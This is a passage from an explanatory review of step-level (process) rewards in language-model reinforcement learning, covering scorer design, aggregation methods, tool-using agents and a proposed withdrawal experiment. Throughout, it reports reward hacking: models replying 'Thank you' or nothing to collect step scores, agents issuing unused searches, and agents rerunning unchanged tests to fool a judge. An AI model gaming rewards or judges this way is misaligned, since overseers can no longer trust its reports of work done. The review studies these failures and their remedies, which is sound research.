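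The clearest examples from actual training come from a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, an agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Its reward model might have learned to give a reward whenever the therapist gets a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would leave, so the system could get more reward by repeating one-minute exercises than by making them longer.

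The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for most real systems, and the Atari games fit it only loosely. But they identify two features that make a task vulnerable: the agent can rarely collect the main reward, and it can easily return to a state that is promising but gives little reward. Step-by-step maths has both to some degree, because a solver can give the right answer only once per problem but can write any number of promising lines.

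### A change in what pays

In the example with A and B, reaching the goal earns a reward of 4 both before and after the designer adds the step reward. The agent has as much reason to finish as before, and it circles only because circling earns more. The worker's motives in the divided-effort model also stay the same.

The step reward's total effect is the same as its direct effect, so this outcome isn't crowding out under Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's definition, even though it looks like a strong case of it. Anyone who worked out the returns could have predicted that the agent would circle.

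Removing the step reward should therefore make finishing the best behaviour again, because finishing would return 3.6 and circling 0. An agent that always found the best policy would go back to finishing. But an agent still in training might not, because after long practice at circling it could reach the goal too rarely to learn that finishing returns more.

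## What has happened when language models were trained on step rewards?

Some language models trained with step rewards collected the rewards and got worse at the task, much as the bicycle agent did. In other training runs, step rewards produced better models than an outcome reward alone, or equally good ones sooner. The worst failures came when engineers simply added up the scores from a learned scorer. Most of the successful runs combined step scores with a check on the final result.

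### How engineers train a scorer

A process reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model that was already good at maths and replaced its final layer, which normally gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single score. They then trained it to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions in which people had marked each step.

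Human marking is expensive, so many researchers label steps automatically. They take a partly finished solution, have a language model complete it several times and count how often it gets the right answer. If 6 of 8 completions are right, the latest step gets a label of 0.75. This label estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point, while the marks in PRM800K record whether the step itself is correct. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from a mistake, and a correct step may not lead to the right answer. Yang and colleagues cite research in which the automatic labels were often worse than human ones.

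Engineers also have to decide what counts as a step. Some systems score every token and others merge neighbouring steps, according to a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

An outcome reward is given at the last token of the answer, and a step reward is given at the last token of each step. All other tokens get zero. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes both arrangements. If engineers use both rewards together, each step gets credit for its own reward, the rewards of all later steps and the outcome reward.

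A scorer that works well at first can become less reliable during training because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the model being trained writes text less and less like the examples the scorer learned from. Even small changes to the text can make a scorer less accurate. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing some of the words in a set of responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%.

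### Early gains and DeepSeek's failed attempt

The clearest early gains came from using scorers to choose among finished answers. A language model writes many solutions to the same problem, and engineers keep the one with the best score. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues, who created PRM800K, tried this with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Liu and colleagues report that a scorer that rated each step picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one that rated whole solutions.

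Training is a harder test of a scorer than scoring the answers of a fixed model, because a model in training becomes more likely to write whatever scores well, including text that the scorer overrates. Some early training runs still succeeded. In one, a scorer trained on easier maths problems helped a model reach 34.0% accuracy on harder ones, slightly above the previous best reinforcement learning result of 33.0%.

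*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reasoning model trained without rewards for intermediate steps. An early version, R1-Zero, earned rewards only for right answers and for using the required format. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also started to check its work and try alternative approaches, although no reward required this.

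DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the reasons were that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. These explanations don't measure how much a better scorer or a different way of using the scores would have helped.

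R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its working, so DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The working became easier to read, but the model did slightly worse on the problems.

### When the scores are added up

Cheng and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the way engineers combine the scores. The usual method adds them up, with or without discounting:

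G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗr_n

They proposed using the lowest score instead. If w is the step with the lowest score in the whole solution, then

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) when t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 when t > w

The table shows a real attempt from their training runs. The model wrote three preparatory "thinking" steps and then six solution steps, several of which were wrong. The last column uses a softened version of the minimum. All the figures leave out the baseline that training subtracts.

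| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
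| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The scorer correctly gave negative scores to the faulty steps here. But with the sum, training makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including step 4, which scored 0.90. The model would even have received a higher total by stopping after the thinking steps (2.71) than it did for the whole attempt (2.54).

Models trained on the sum did learn to write thinking steps without solving the problem. Training collapsed after about 25 updates. By update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five sets of maths problems, down from 39.5% before training. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

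The step reward's direct effect is enough to explain this result, as it was with the agent that circled between A and B, so the result isn't evidence that the reward weakened some other cause of problem-solving.

### What taking the minimum changes

With the strict minimum, the first seven steps in the table would each get −0.70, and the last two would get 0 because they came after the worst step. Strong early steps can no longer make up for a bad one later. Padding no longer helps either, because twenty lines that each score 0.9 have a sum of 18 but a minimum of only 0.9.

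In practice Cheng and colleagues used the softened version, which multiplies each score by a weight:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r_1/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]

They then add up the weighted scores as usual. Low scores get large weights, and as T approaches zero, only the worst step counts. The table uses a T of 1, and the training runs used 0.1. Every step in the table now has a negative return, as it would with an outcome reward after a wrong answer. Step 5, where the first mistake occurs, has the most negative return.

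Using the minimum still gives a model one incentive to write less, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The three thinking steps alone would get 0.75, far more than the full attempt. Even so, models trained this way kept solving problems for more than 200 updates.

Liu and colleagues describe two other ways to stop scores from accumulating: a method by Gao and colleagues that caps high step scores, and another that rewards the difference between neighbouring scores, much as potential-based shaping does.

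### Three ways to train on the same problems

Cheng and colleagues trained three base models on about 8,000 maths problems under three conditions. The first used only step scores, with the softened minimum. The second used only an outcome reward of 1 for each right answer. The third used step scores on every problem and added the outcome reward on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy over the five test sets.

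| Training | 7B general model | 7B maths model | 1.5B maths model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Step scores only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores, plus outcome reward on 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as the outcome reward, and combining the two did best with every base model. On one test set, models trained with step scores matched the accuracy of the outcome-only model with about 30% as many updates.

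The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on one test set of 40 problems. The combined model got 82.5% of them right, while the models trained with only one kind of reward got 60%. On the other four sets it averaged 46.0%, and the outcome-only model averaged 45.3%. The smaller maths model and the general model are better evidence for combining rewards, because their leads of about three points remain without that test set. All the figures come from the best saved version of each model, which favours any method whose performance falls later in training.

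### Failures that remained

Runs that used only step scores later went wrong. In the one that Cheng and colleagues describe most closely, step scores rose sharply around update 270 while the share of right answers dropped. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The same problem appeared in every experiment that used step scores alone.

The scorer rates each step based only on the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you" contains no mathematical mistake, so it gets a high score. A scorer applied to the complete reply could catch this, and so can an outcome reward, which is zero for an empty answer. With outcome rewards on just 10% of problems, the model did not develop this habit.

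Another version of the method compared attempts in a way that penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps separately.

An outcome reward did not prevent every failure either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores in a run that also used an outcome reward, training collapsed at update 365. A few long, repetitive replies had passed the check for right answers, and within five updates the model was repeating itself much more. The researchers tried giving such replies no outcome reward, but the model then repeated itself in ways their detector missed. The step scorer could not help because its training data contained no examples of this behaviour.

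### Searches that agents did not use

An agent with tools can also produce steps that look useful and contribute nothing. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web, reading pages and consulting databases. Engineers usually train them on a mixture of two rewards:

R = λ × format reward + (1 − λ) × answer reward

The format reward depends on whether the agent writes its tool calls correctly. Neither reward depends on whether the agent uses what it finds. Ma and colleagues call the result tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns high rewards while its reasoning doesn't depend on what its tools return.

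To show the problem, the researchers replaced the text of search results with the single word "content". An agent trained on the usual rewards continued as if it had found the information. When they retrained the same kind of agent with a wider choice of tools, 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened web pages. It answered less accurately than the original agent on five of seven sets of questions.

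The agent did not earn more format reward for each extra search, so that reward alone can't explain why it searched so often. Ma and colleagues think that one tool happened to lead to rewards early in training, so the agent used it more and had fewer chances to learn what the others could do. On this account, the agent is more like Schwartz's students, who settled on one winning sequence of button presses, than like a worker paid by the piece.

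*Proof-of-Use* adds step rewards as a remedy. After each tool call, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and cite the passages it will use. It earns 1 if the verdict and citations are consistent and the passages exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could satisfy this rule by citing passages at random, so another reward tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. The researchers replace the cited passages with irrelevant text and measure how far the probability of a "helpful" verdict falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, they insert a relevant-looking passage and reward a rise in that probability instead.

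Another reward depends on how well the cited passages support the final answer. As the agent becomes more accurate, the weight on this reward shrinks and the weight on correct answers grows.

A language model acting as judge gave agents trained this way an average score of 67.4 across the seven sets of questions, compared with 60.2 for the agent with the usual rewards and the same tools. But the new agents were also trained on worked examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5, and used a different reply format. Training on those examples alone gave much lower scores, so the gain did not come from imitation alone, though the examples may have contributed to it.

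### Tests rerun to satisfy a judge

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of an agent performing steps for the reward. The researchers trained agents to fix software and use a computer's command line. Each agent first wrote a plan with several stages, such as finding the fault, repairing it and testing the repair. It earned an outcome reward for completing the task and a stage reward for meeting each stage's requirements. Programs checked some requirements, and a language model judged the rest.

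The judge was easy to mislead. If a stage required repeated attempts to fix and retest the software, an agent could earn the reward by running the same test several times without changing anything. Wang and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. The checks penalise flagged commands but don't reward clean ones, so an agent can't collect rewards by issuing lots of harmless commands.

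They tested this remedy by training the same 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without the penalty.

| Model | Software problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% |
| Outcome and stage rewards, no penalty | 49.4% |
| Outcome and stage rewards, with penalty | 56.0% |

Without the penalty, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training. It also made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the penalty, which hardly ever repeated commands. The repetition filled the agent's limited working text and did little to solve the problems. Yet the agent still solved more problems than it had before training, so the stage and outcome rewards together helped even while it was exploiting the judge.

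The size of the rewards also limits the damage. A completed task is worth 1 and a failed one −1. A stage reward adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful attempt, but only 0.2 in a failed one.

| Attempt | Stage meets its requirements | Stage doesn't meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fails | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Every stage of a successful attempt gets a higher reward than any stage of a failed one. A flagged command gets at most −1, whatever else happens. The stage rewards apply only when none of the attempts at a task succeeds or at least three quarters do. Otherwise, the agent learns from the outcome reward alone, because the mix of successes and failures already gives it plenty to learn from.

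On the software problems, the full method beat training on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent improved for 15 updates but fell back to about its starting level by update 20, while the agent trained with the full method improved throughout. That fall makes the outcome-only run a weak baseline, and a more stable one might have narrowed the gap. On command-line tasks, the outcome-only agent improved slowly and unevenly, and the full method beat that agent's best result within 30 updates.

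Wang and colleagues also followed a larger model on one difficult task. The model failed at the start and after 40 and 80 updates, receiving an outcome reward of −1 each time. Across these three failures, the number of stages that met their requirements went from 2 out of 8 to 4 out of 7 and then 5 out of 6. The model solved the task at update 120. The stage rewards could therefore distinguish between failures that received the same outcome reward.

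### Step rewards for right answers only

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use step scores only to compare attempts that got the right answer. *Posterior-GRPO*, a method for writing code, adds a step reward only if the program passes its tests. *PAPO* gives every attempt an outcome advantage and then uses step scores to rank the correct attempts. *VeriGate* (2026) also uses a check on the final answer to control step-level training. Its stated reason is that a reliable answer check is hard to exploit, while a learned scorer can be biased or badly calibrated.

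The earlier example of four attempts at a maths problem shows the difference. A right answer earned 1 and each step that looked sound earned 0.2. The table gives the advantages under a simple version of each method.

| Attempt | Answer | Sound-looking steps | Steps always count | Steps count only with a right answer | Steps rank right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 3 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
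| B | right | 1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| C | wrong | 6 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| D | wrong | 0 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

Under either of the newer methods, C no longer gets credit for its six plausible lines. Ranking also gives the model something to learn when every attempt is right and the outcome advantages are therefore all zero.

These methods can still reward padding. If A's two extra steps add nothing, training will encourage them anyway, because A and B are both right and A scores higher. The methods also don't help with problems that the model always gets wrong, where an outcome reward provides no training signal either. A step reward could be most useful on these problems, but a model can also do the most harm there by exploiting it.

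Two other methods are meant to keep more of the information from wrong answers. *PROF* uses the step scores to choose which attempts to train on. It keeps right answers with high scores and wrong answers with low ones, and discards attempts where the two kinds of reward conflict. *VPPO* looks for the first faulty step, rewards the steps before it and penalises only what follows.

In *PAPO*, Liu and colleagues report that training on step scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse. Multiplying the step score by the outcome reward ensured that wrong answers earned no reward, but it gave only small and inconsistent gains over using the outcome reward alone.

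Step rewards can also work without a learned scorer. In the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, where step rewards alone beat outcome rewards alone, a program checked the steps. The model answered 57.4% of problems correctly when steps carried half the weight, and 61.1% when they carried nine tenths. The last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the answer, so the model also earned step rewards for getting the answer right. Each figure comes from a single training run of a very small model, and Palandye and colleagues call the differences indicative rather than statistically confirmed.

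Even with this checker, the share of steps that earned a reward fell from 79% to 64% on the sample of 45 problems after the model was trained on steps alone. Its solutions did not stay short, despite a penalty for using more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference. With 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the outcome, the share of rewarded steps rose to 84%.

Researchers still disagree about whether step rewards are worth the effort in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training with outcome rewards can be as efficient as training with step rewards if the training attempts cover enough of the possibilities. They think it is still unclear whether process reward models have failed because of a basic limitation or because they were used poorly.

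### An exploited scorer or a lost habit?

When a model trained with step rewards gets worse, it may be exploiting mistakes in the scorer. The step rewards may instead be displacing a useful habit the model had learned from the outcome reward, such as checking an answer by a second method, and this could happen even if every score were accurate. A more accurate scorer would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

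The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations. In the run that added up scores, Cheng and colleagues used step scores from the start, and training collapsed within 25 updates, so the outcome reward hardly had time to teach anything that the step scores could displace. The agents that reran their tests were clearly exploiting a judge, but the published measurements don't show whether they also lost useful habits, such as reading the relevant files before making a change.

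A better experiment would first train a model on outcomes alone until it regularly checked its answers. The researchers would then make several copies and continue training each with a different reward. A program should be able to verify every step of the solutions, as it can in algebra. The step rewards should have the same average size and spread in each copy that gets them.

| Copy | Reward from then on |
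|---|---|
| Outcome only | Right answers |
| Learned scorer | Right answers, plus scores from a process reward model |
| Accurate checker | Right answers, plus points for steps that the program has verified |
| Yoked | Right answers, plus the step points that the accurate-checker copy earned |

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a design borrowed from experiments on learned helplessness in dogs. One copy of a language model had a 90% chance of a reward after giving a particular answer and a 10% chance after any other. Its twin, the yoked copy, received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. In the experiment proposed here, the yoked copy would likewise get the same step points as its twin, whatever it wrote. The researchers would copy the total for each attempt, because the twins' solutions would have different numbers of steps.

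If only the copy with the learned scorer stopped checking its answers, the likely cause would be mistakes in the scorer. If the copy with the accurate checker stopped too, while the yoked copy continued, then rewarding those particular steps would have displaced the habit of checking answers. If the yoked copy also stopped, the cause could be the extra variation in the rewards, which makes it harder to learn from right answers.

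The researchers would also have to record the length of the solutions, because a model that reaches its length limit while writing rewarded steps has no room left to check its answer. Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit would show whether the habit of checking had weakened or the model had only run out of room.

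## Can accurate step rewards still do harm, during training or after withdrawal?

Accurate step rewards can still do harm during training, mainly by outweighing the outcome reward or by keeping the model on one familiar approach. There is less evidence of harm after withdrawal. In one simulation, an agent that lost its reward became less active than an agent that never had one, but nobody seems to have tested a current language model this way.

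### How a tiny step reward can count as much as a right answer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common version of the training method described earlier, which compares each attempt with the average of its group. It also divides the difference by the standard deviation:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / standard deviation

This keeps advantages similar in size across problems, but it can magnify trivial differences. Here are two groups of two attempts.

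| Group | Totals | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt fails and one succeeds | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| Both fail, and one earns a little for its steps | 0 and 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | −1 and +1 |

Training encourages the slightly better failure as strongly as the real success. The step score may be accurate, since one failed attempt really was a little better than the other. Reducing the weight on step rewards doesn't help, because totals of 0 and 0.001 would still give the same advantages. On problems that the model always gets wrong, the step reward alone therefore determines what training encourages, which is useful if the steps lead towards a right answer.

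One remedy is to set a minimum for the standard deviation used as the divisor. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, used a minimum of 0.05 in one training run of a model that works in English and eight Indian languages. With that minimum, the advantages in the second row would be −0.1 and +0.1. In one set of tasks, 44% of groups had a standard deviation below 0.05, so such small differences can be common. Because the researchers changed several other things in the same run, their results don't show how much the minimum helped.

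### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO also gives an attempt no more credit for meeting two goals than for meeting one if the only other attempt in the group meets neither. Reward totals of 0 and 2 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposes normalising each reward within the group before adding them. In the same example, meeting both goals then gives an attempt twice the advantage of meeting one. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of problems.

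In the comparison, each method trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools. One reward depended on whether the model made the correct tool calls, and another on whether it used the required format. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
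| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. This may be because the format reward ran only from 0 to 1, while the reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3. *Decomposer*, a 2026 paper on turning music into computer programs, describes more generally how the rewards that vary most can dominate when engineers add rewards before normalising them.

Normalising answer and step rewards separately can make the problem of tiny step rewards worse. Suppose attempt A gets the right answer and no step reward, while attempt B gets a wrong answer and a step reward of 0.01. If GRPO normalises the combined reward, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. With separate normalisation, A gets +1 for its answer and −1 for its steps, which cancel out. Multiplying the step advantage by a small weight after normalisation prevents this. With a weight of 0.1, A would get +0.9.

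Maths experiments by Liu and colleagues show that an accurate extra reward can lead models to get fewer answers right. They gave models one reward for a right answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. The second reward applies to the whole response rather than to each step, but a program can measure length without error. The models learned to keep their responses short within about 100 updates, and got fewer answers right during that period. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model later did on competition problems.

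| Training | Right answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for right answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the model having less room to reason. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because the length reward was still much easier to get. Giving that reward only for right answers worked better.

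*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports similar evidence for rewards that judge the process. Adding a process reward improved a model's results on all seven test sets, but when the model received this reward even for wrong outcomes, its reward stalled or declined later in training.

### When the model stops trying alternatives

Suppose a model usually solves a kind of problem by a familiar method, but uses a better one in 5% of attempts. In eight attempts at a problem, it has a 34% chance of using the better method at least once. Now suppose step rewards strengthen the familiar method until the model uses the better one in only 0.5% of attempts. The chance falls to 4%. Every rewarded step may be correct, but training can rarely strengthen the better method because the model hardly ever tries it.

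*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this limit in small language models that first learned from games played by an ideal reasoner and were then trained with outcome rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the models changed their action after a failure about as often as the ideal reasoner would. Reinforcement learning made their choices more decisive, but they learned to switch only if they already tried the right action often enough. They learned some of the missing switches after four to eight times as much training. A narrow search can therefore delay learning without preventing it, even without step rewards.

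Step rewards can also widen a model's search. If a solution requires three unusual steps and the model takes each one 10% of the time, it will complete all three in only one attempt in a thousand. Rewarding the first step makes it more common, so the model has more chances to try the second. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that step rewards can in this way lead a model to behaviour that an outcome reward would never reach. Whether they widen or narrow the search depends largely on which route they reward.

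Training can also weaken behaviour that no reward covers. Raj and colleagues trained one version of their model on maths, structured data, office tools and multiple-choice questions. On a scale of 0 to 100, its score for finding answers in passages rose by 11.7 points in English but fell by 19.3 points in Indian languages. None of the rewards required an answer in an Indian language. When the model's attempts at the same problem used different scripts, those in the Latin alphabet received higher rewards on average, though the researchers don't claim that the script caused the difference. Most of the rewards were for finished answers rather than intermediate steps.

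### Keeping novelty bonuses from taking over

Designers of game-playing agents have a similar problem with novelty bonuses. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) trains one policy with the bonus and another without it. The two take turns collecting experience, and the method automatically adjusts the weight on the bonus, reducing it when the agent no longer needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues point out that the method doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

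Methods that cancel the agent's bonuses with later penalties do have such a guarantee, but the penalties can become enormous. Because the agent discounts later penalties, each one must be larger than the bonus it cancels. If γ is 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 moves requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. This is why agents whose bonuses were all cancelled at the end of an attempt never scored a point in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

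Two rewards that each work well alone can also cause problems when combined. *Motif* (2023) used a language model's preferences to create an additional reward for agents playing the dungeon game *NetHack*. Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. But the paper also reports cases of "misalignment by composition", in which combining an added reward that worked well alone with a task reward produced an agent that did not do the task as intended.

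### An agent that lost its reward

The closest artificial counterpart to Deci's result comes from *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition between striatal learning systems* (Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller, 2013). They built a simulated agent with two learning systems, based on theories about the striatum, to explain the undermining effect.

The habitual system remembers which actions have paid well in each situation. It is quick, but it doesn't know where an action leads and is slow to change. The goal-directed system learns a map of what each action does and searches it for a good plan, which takes time. The agent searches its map only when

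value of better information > average reward × search time

An agent that has been earning a lot loses more by stopping to think, so a high average reward favours habit.

The agent also receives a learning bonus whenever an action changes its map. The bonus is proportional to the change and disappears once the map is accurate. Only the goal-directed system uses this bonus, because the habitual system has no map.

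Boedecker and colleagues tested agents in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a toy monkey and two boxes, one that starts music and one that stops it. To use an object, an agent has to place both its eye and its hand on it. One agent earned a reward of 1 for getting the music on and the lights off, while another had only the bonus for learning. Both agents lost 0.02 for each action and gained 0.005 for doing nothing.

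The researchers made the goal almost worthless after 50 or 200 attempts. When they did this early, the first agent's activity dropped sharply, while the agent that had never had an external reward stayed active. The second agent became equally inactive only much later, when it had little left to learn. The external reward therefore made the first agent lose activity earlier, but the gap between the two agents wasn't permanent.

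The drop occurred because the external reward had strengthened the habitual system. That system kept returning the agent to the goal and cut short its exploration, so it learned one part of the playroom thoroughly and little about the rest. When the goal lost its value, there was little to lose by thinking, and the goal-directed system took over. But the agent was now in a region where it had nothing left to learn, so doing nothing was the best option it could find.

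This explanation depends on how far ahead the agent looks for its bonus. In the main version, it counts only the bonus from its next action. Suppose it must make three moves to earn a learning bonus of 0.5, with a penalty of 0.02 for each move, and it discounts rewards by 5% a move. Looking one move ahead, it finds a penalty and no bonus, so it does nothing. If it included the bonus when searching its whole map, the three moves would be worth about 0.39 after penalties, and it would go. When the researchers applied the bonus globally like this, the drop in activity was much smaller.

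They prefer the short-sighted version because it fits the psychological findings better, but no independent evidence supports it. They suggest testing it by showing people a surprising event and varying how many steps it takes to make the event happen again. If people explore much less when the event is several steps away, that would support the short-sighted version.

The simulation shows that an agent can end up below an unrewarded one without inferring anything about its motives or feeling controlled. The rule for the learning bonus never changes, but the external reward affects where the agent can still earn it. The simulation explains the first human experiments less well, because its agent had 50 attempts to form a habit, while Lepper's nursery children drew for a certificate only once. Its external reward was also for reaching a goal rather than for intermediate steps, although rewarding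 steps along one route could create the same kind of habit.

Another experiment suggests that expecting a large reward can do harm before anyone withdraws it. The researchers fixed the average reward in the formula at 1 to represent the promise of a large reward. The agent then spent much less time thinking and never solved a version of the task that needed a long sequence of actions.

### Fading a step reward to zero

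Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain how their fading method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, works. The agent keeps one set of estimates for the task reward and another for the added reward, which the paper calls advice. It chooses the action with the highest value of

task estimate + ξ × advice estimate

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0, by the same amount after each attempt. Suppose an agent in a maze estimates the task return at 0.6 for going right and 0.5 for going left, and the advice adds 0.3 for going left.

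| Weight on the advice | Right | Left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | Left |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.56 | Right |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Right |

The agent doesn't have to remove the advice from its task estimates later, because they never include it. The agent still needs enough experience of the task to make those estimates accurate.

In a four-square maze, an agent whose advice pointed away from the goal still learned the best route. Good advice helped only a little there, but it sped up learning more in a larger maze and in balancing a pole on a cart. However, the researchers chose how fast to fade the advice after trying several speeds. Fading over 5 attempts worked best for the bad advice in the small maze, and fading over 50 worked best for the good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the speed as well.

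Fading out a novelty bonus worked badly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forbes and colleagues reduced the bonus's weight to zero over the first half of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered, even though the game's own rewards were still available.

Without a comparison to an agent that never had a bonus, we can't tell whether this apparent undermining effect is real. Points are so rare in this game that such an agent would probably have done badly throughout. The agent whose bonus was faded out may have needed it to keep finding points, and may have ended up no worse than if it had never received one.

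### What language models do when a reward changes

An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that an outcome reward may not maintain every useful behaviour. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. The model's language stayed consistent with the reward but gradually became less consistent without it. The researchers didn't remove the reward partway through training. If they had, the model might well have started mixing languages, but the experiment can't show whether it would have ended up worse than a model that never had the reward.

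Raj and colleagues first trained a version of their model with rewards that included following instructions in Indian languages. Partway through training, they replaced the automatic checks with a language model acting as judge. The model's score for finding answers in an Indian-language passage then fell from 50.4 to 17.7. When they trained it to imitate its earlier self, with no task reward, the score recovered to 47.1.

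The old rewards hadn't directly covered this skill, and the judge introduced new incentives, perhaps including one for longer answers, so the drop could have come from the new reward rather than from the loss of the old ones. The recovery doesn't show that the model had kept the skill without using it, because it could have relearned the skill through imitation.

The experiment in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* included copies of a model that received no rewards in the first phase. All the copies then learned a new task with rewards. Copies whose earlier rewards had depended on their answers improved by 3.8 percentage points more than the unrewarded copies, measured by average performance during the new task. Yoked copies, which had received the same rewards whatever they answered, did about as well as the unrewarded copies.

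This is the opposite of an undermining effect, but much of the benefit came from practice, since copies that only imitated the rewarded copies' answers gained almost as much. The experiment also measured how fast models learned under new rewards, whereas Deci measured what people did when no reward was available.

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) tested adding rewards rather than withdrawing them. Its models first explored without rewards and then trained with them, much as the psychologist Edward Tolman's rats learned their way round a maze before they found food there. These models slightly outperformed models rewarded throughout, although a larger model did worse on some tests than it had before training.

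### A withdrawal test for language models

The withdrawal test described at the start compares a copy of a model that loses its step rewards with one that never had any. Nobody seems to have run it on a current language model. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related experiment but doesn't run it. Researchers would train a model to follow a rule using human feedback, then reward it only for completing tasks and measure how much training it takes before the model breaks the rule. They would also try the two phases in the opposite order.

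Suppose a withdrawal test measures how often a model checks an answer before giving it, and the step reward raises this from 40% of solutions to 50%. The table gives invented results after both copies have continued training with the outcome reward alone.

| Result | Copy that lost its step rewards | Copy that never had them |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour persists | 50% | 38% |
| The step reward's effect disappears | 38% | 38% |
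| The behaviour overshoots | 30% | 38% |

Only the last row would match the undermining effect. A fall from 50% to 38% would mean only that the step reward had no lasting effect, though it might alarm an engineer.

An overshoot could happen if the step reward made checking more common but less useful. The model might learn to check easy sums that it would have got right anyway. With only the outcome reward left, those checks would use up limited response space without improving the answer. Training might then discourage checking in general, including on hard problems where it used to help. The other copy might keep its fewer, more useful checks.

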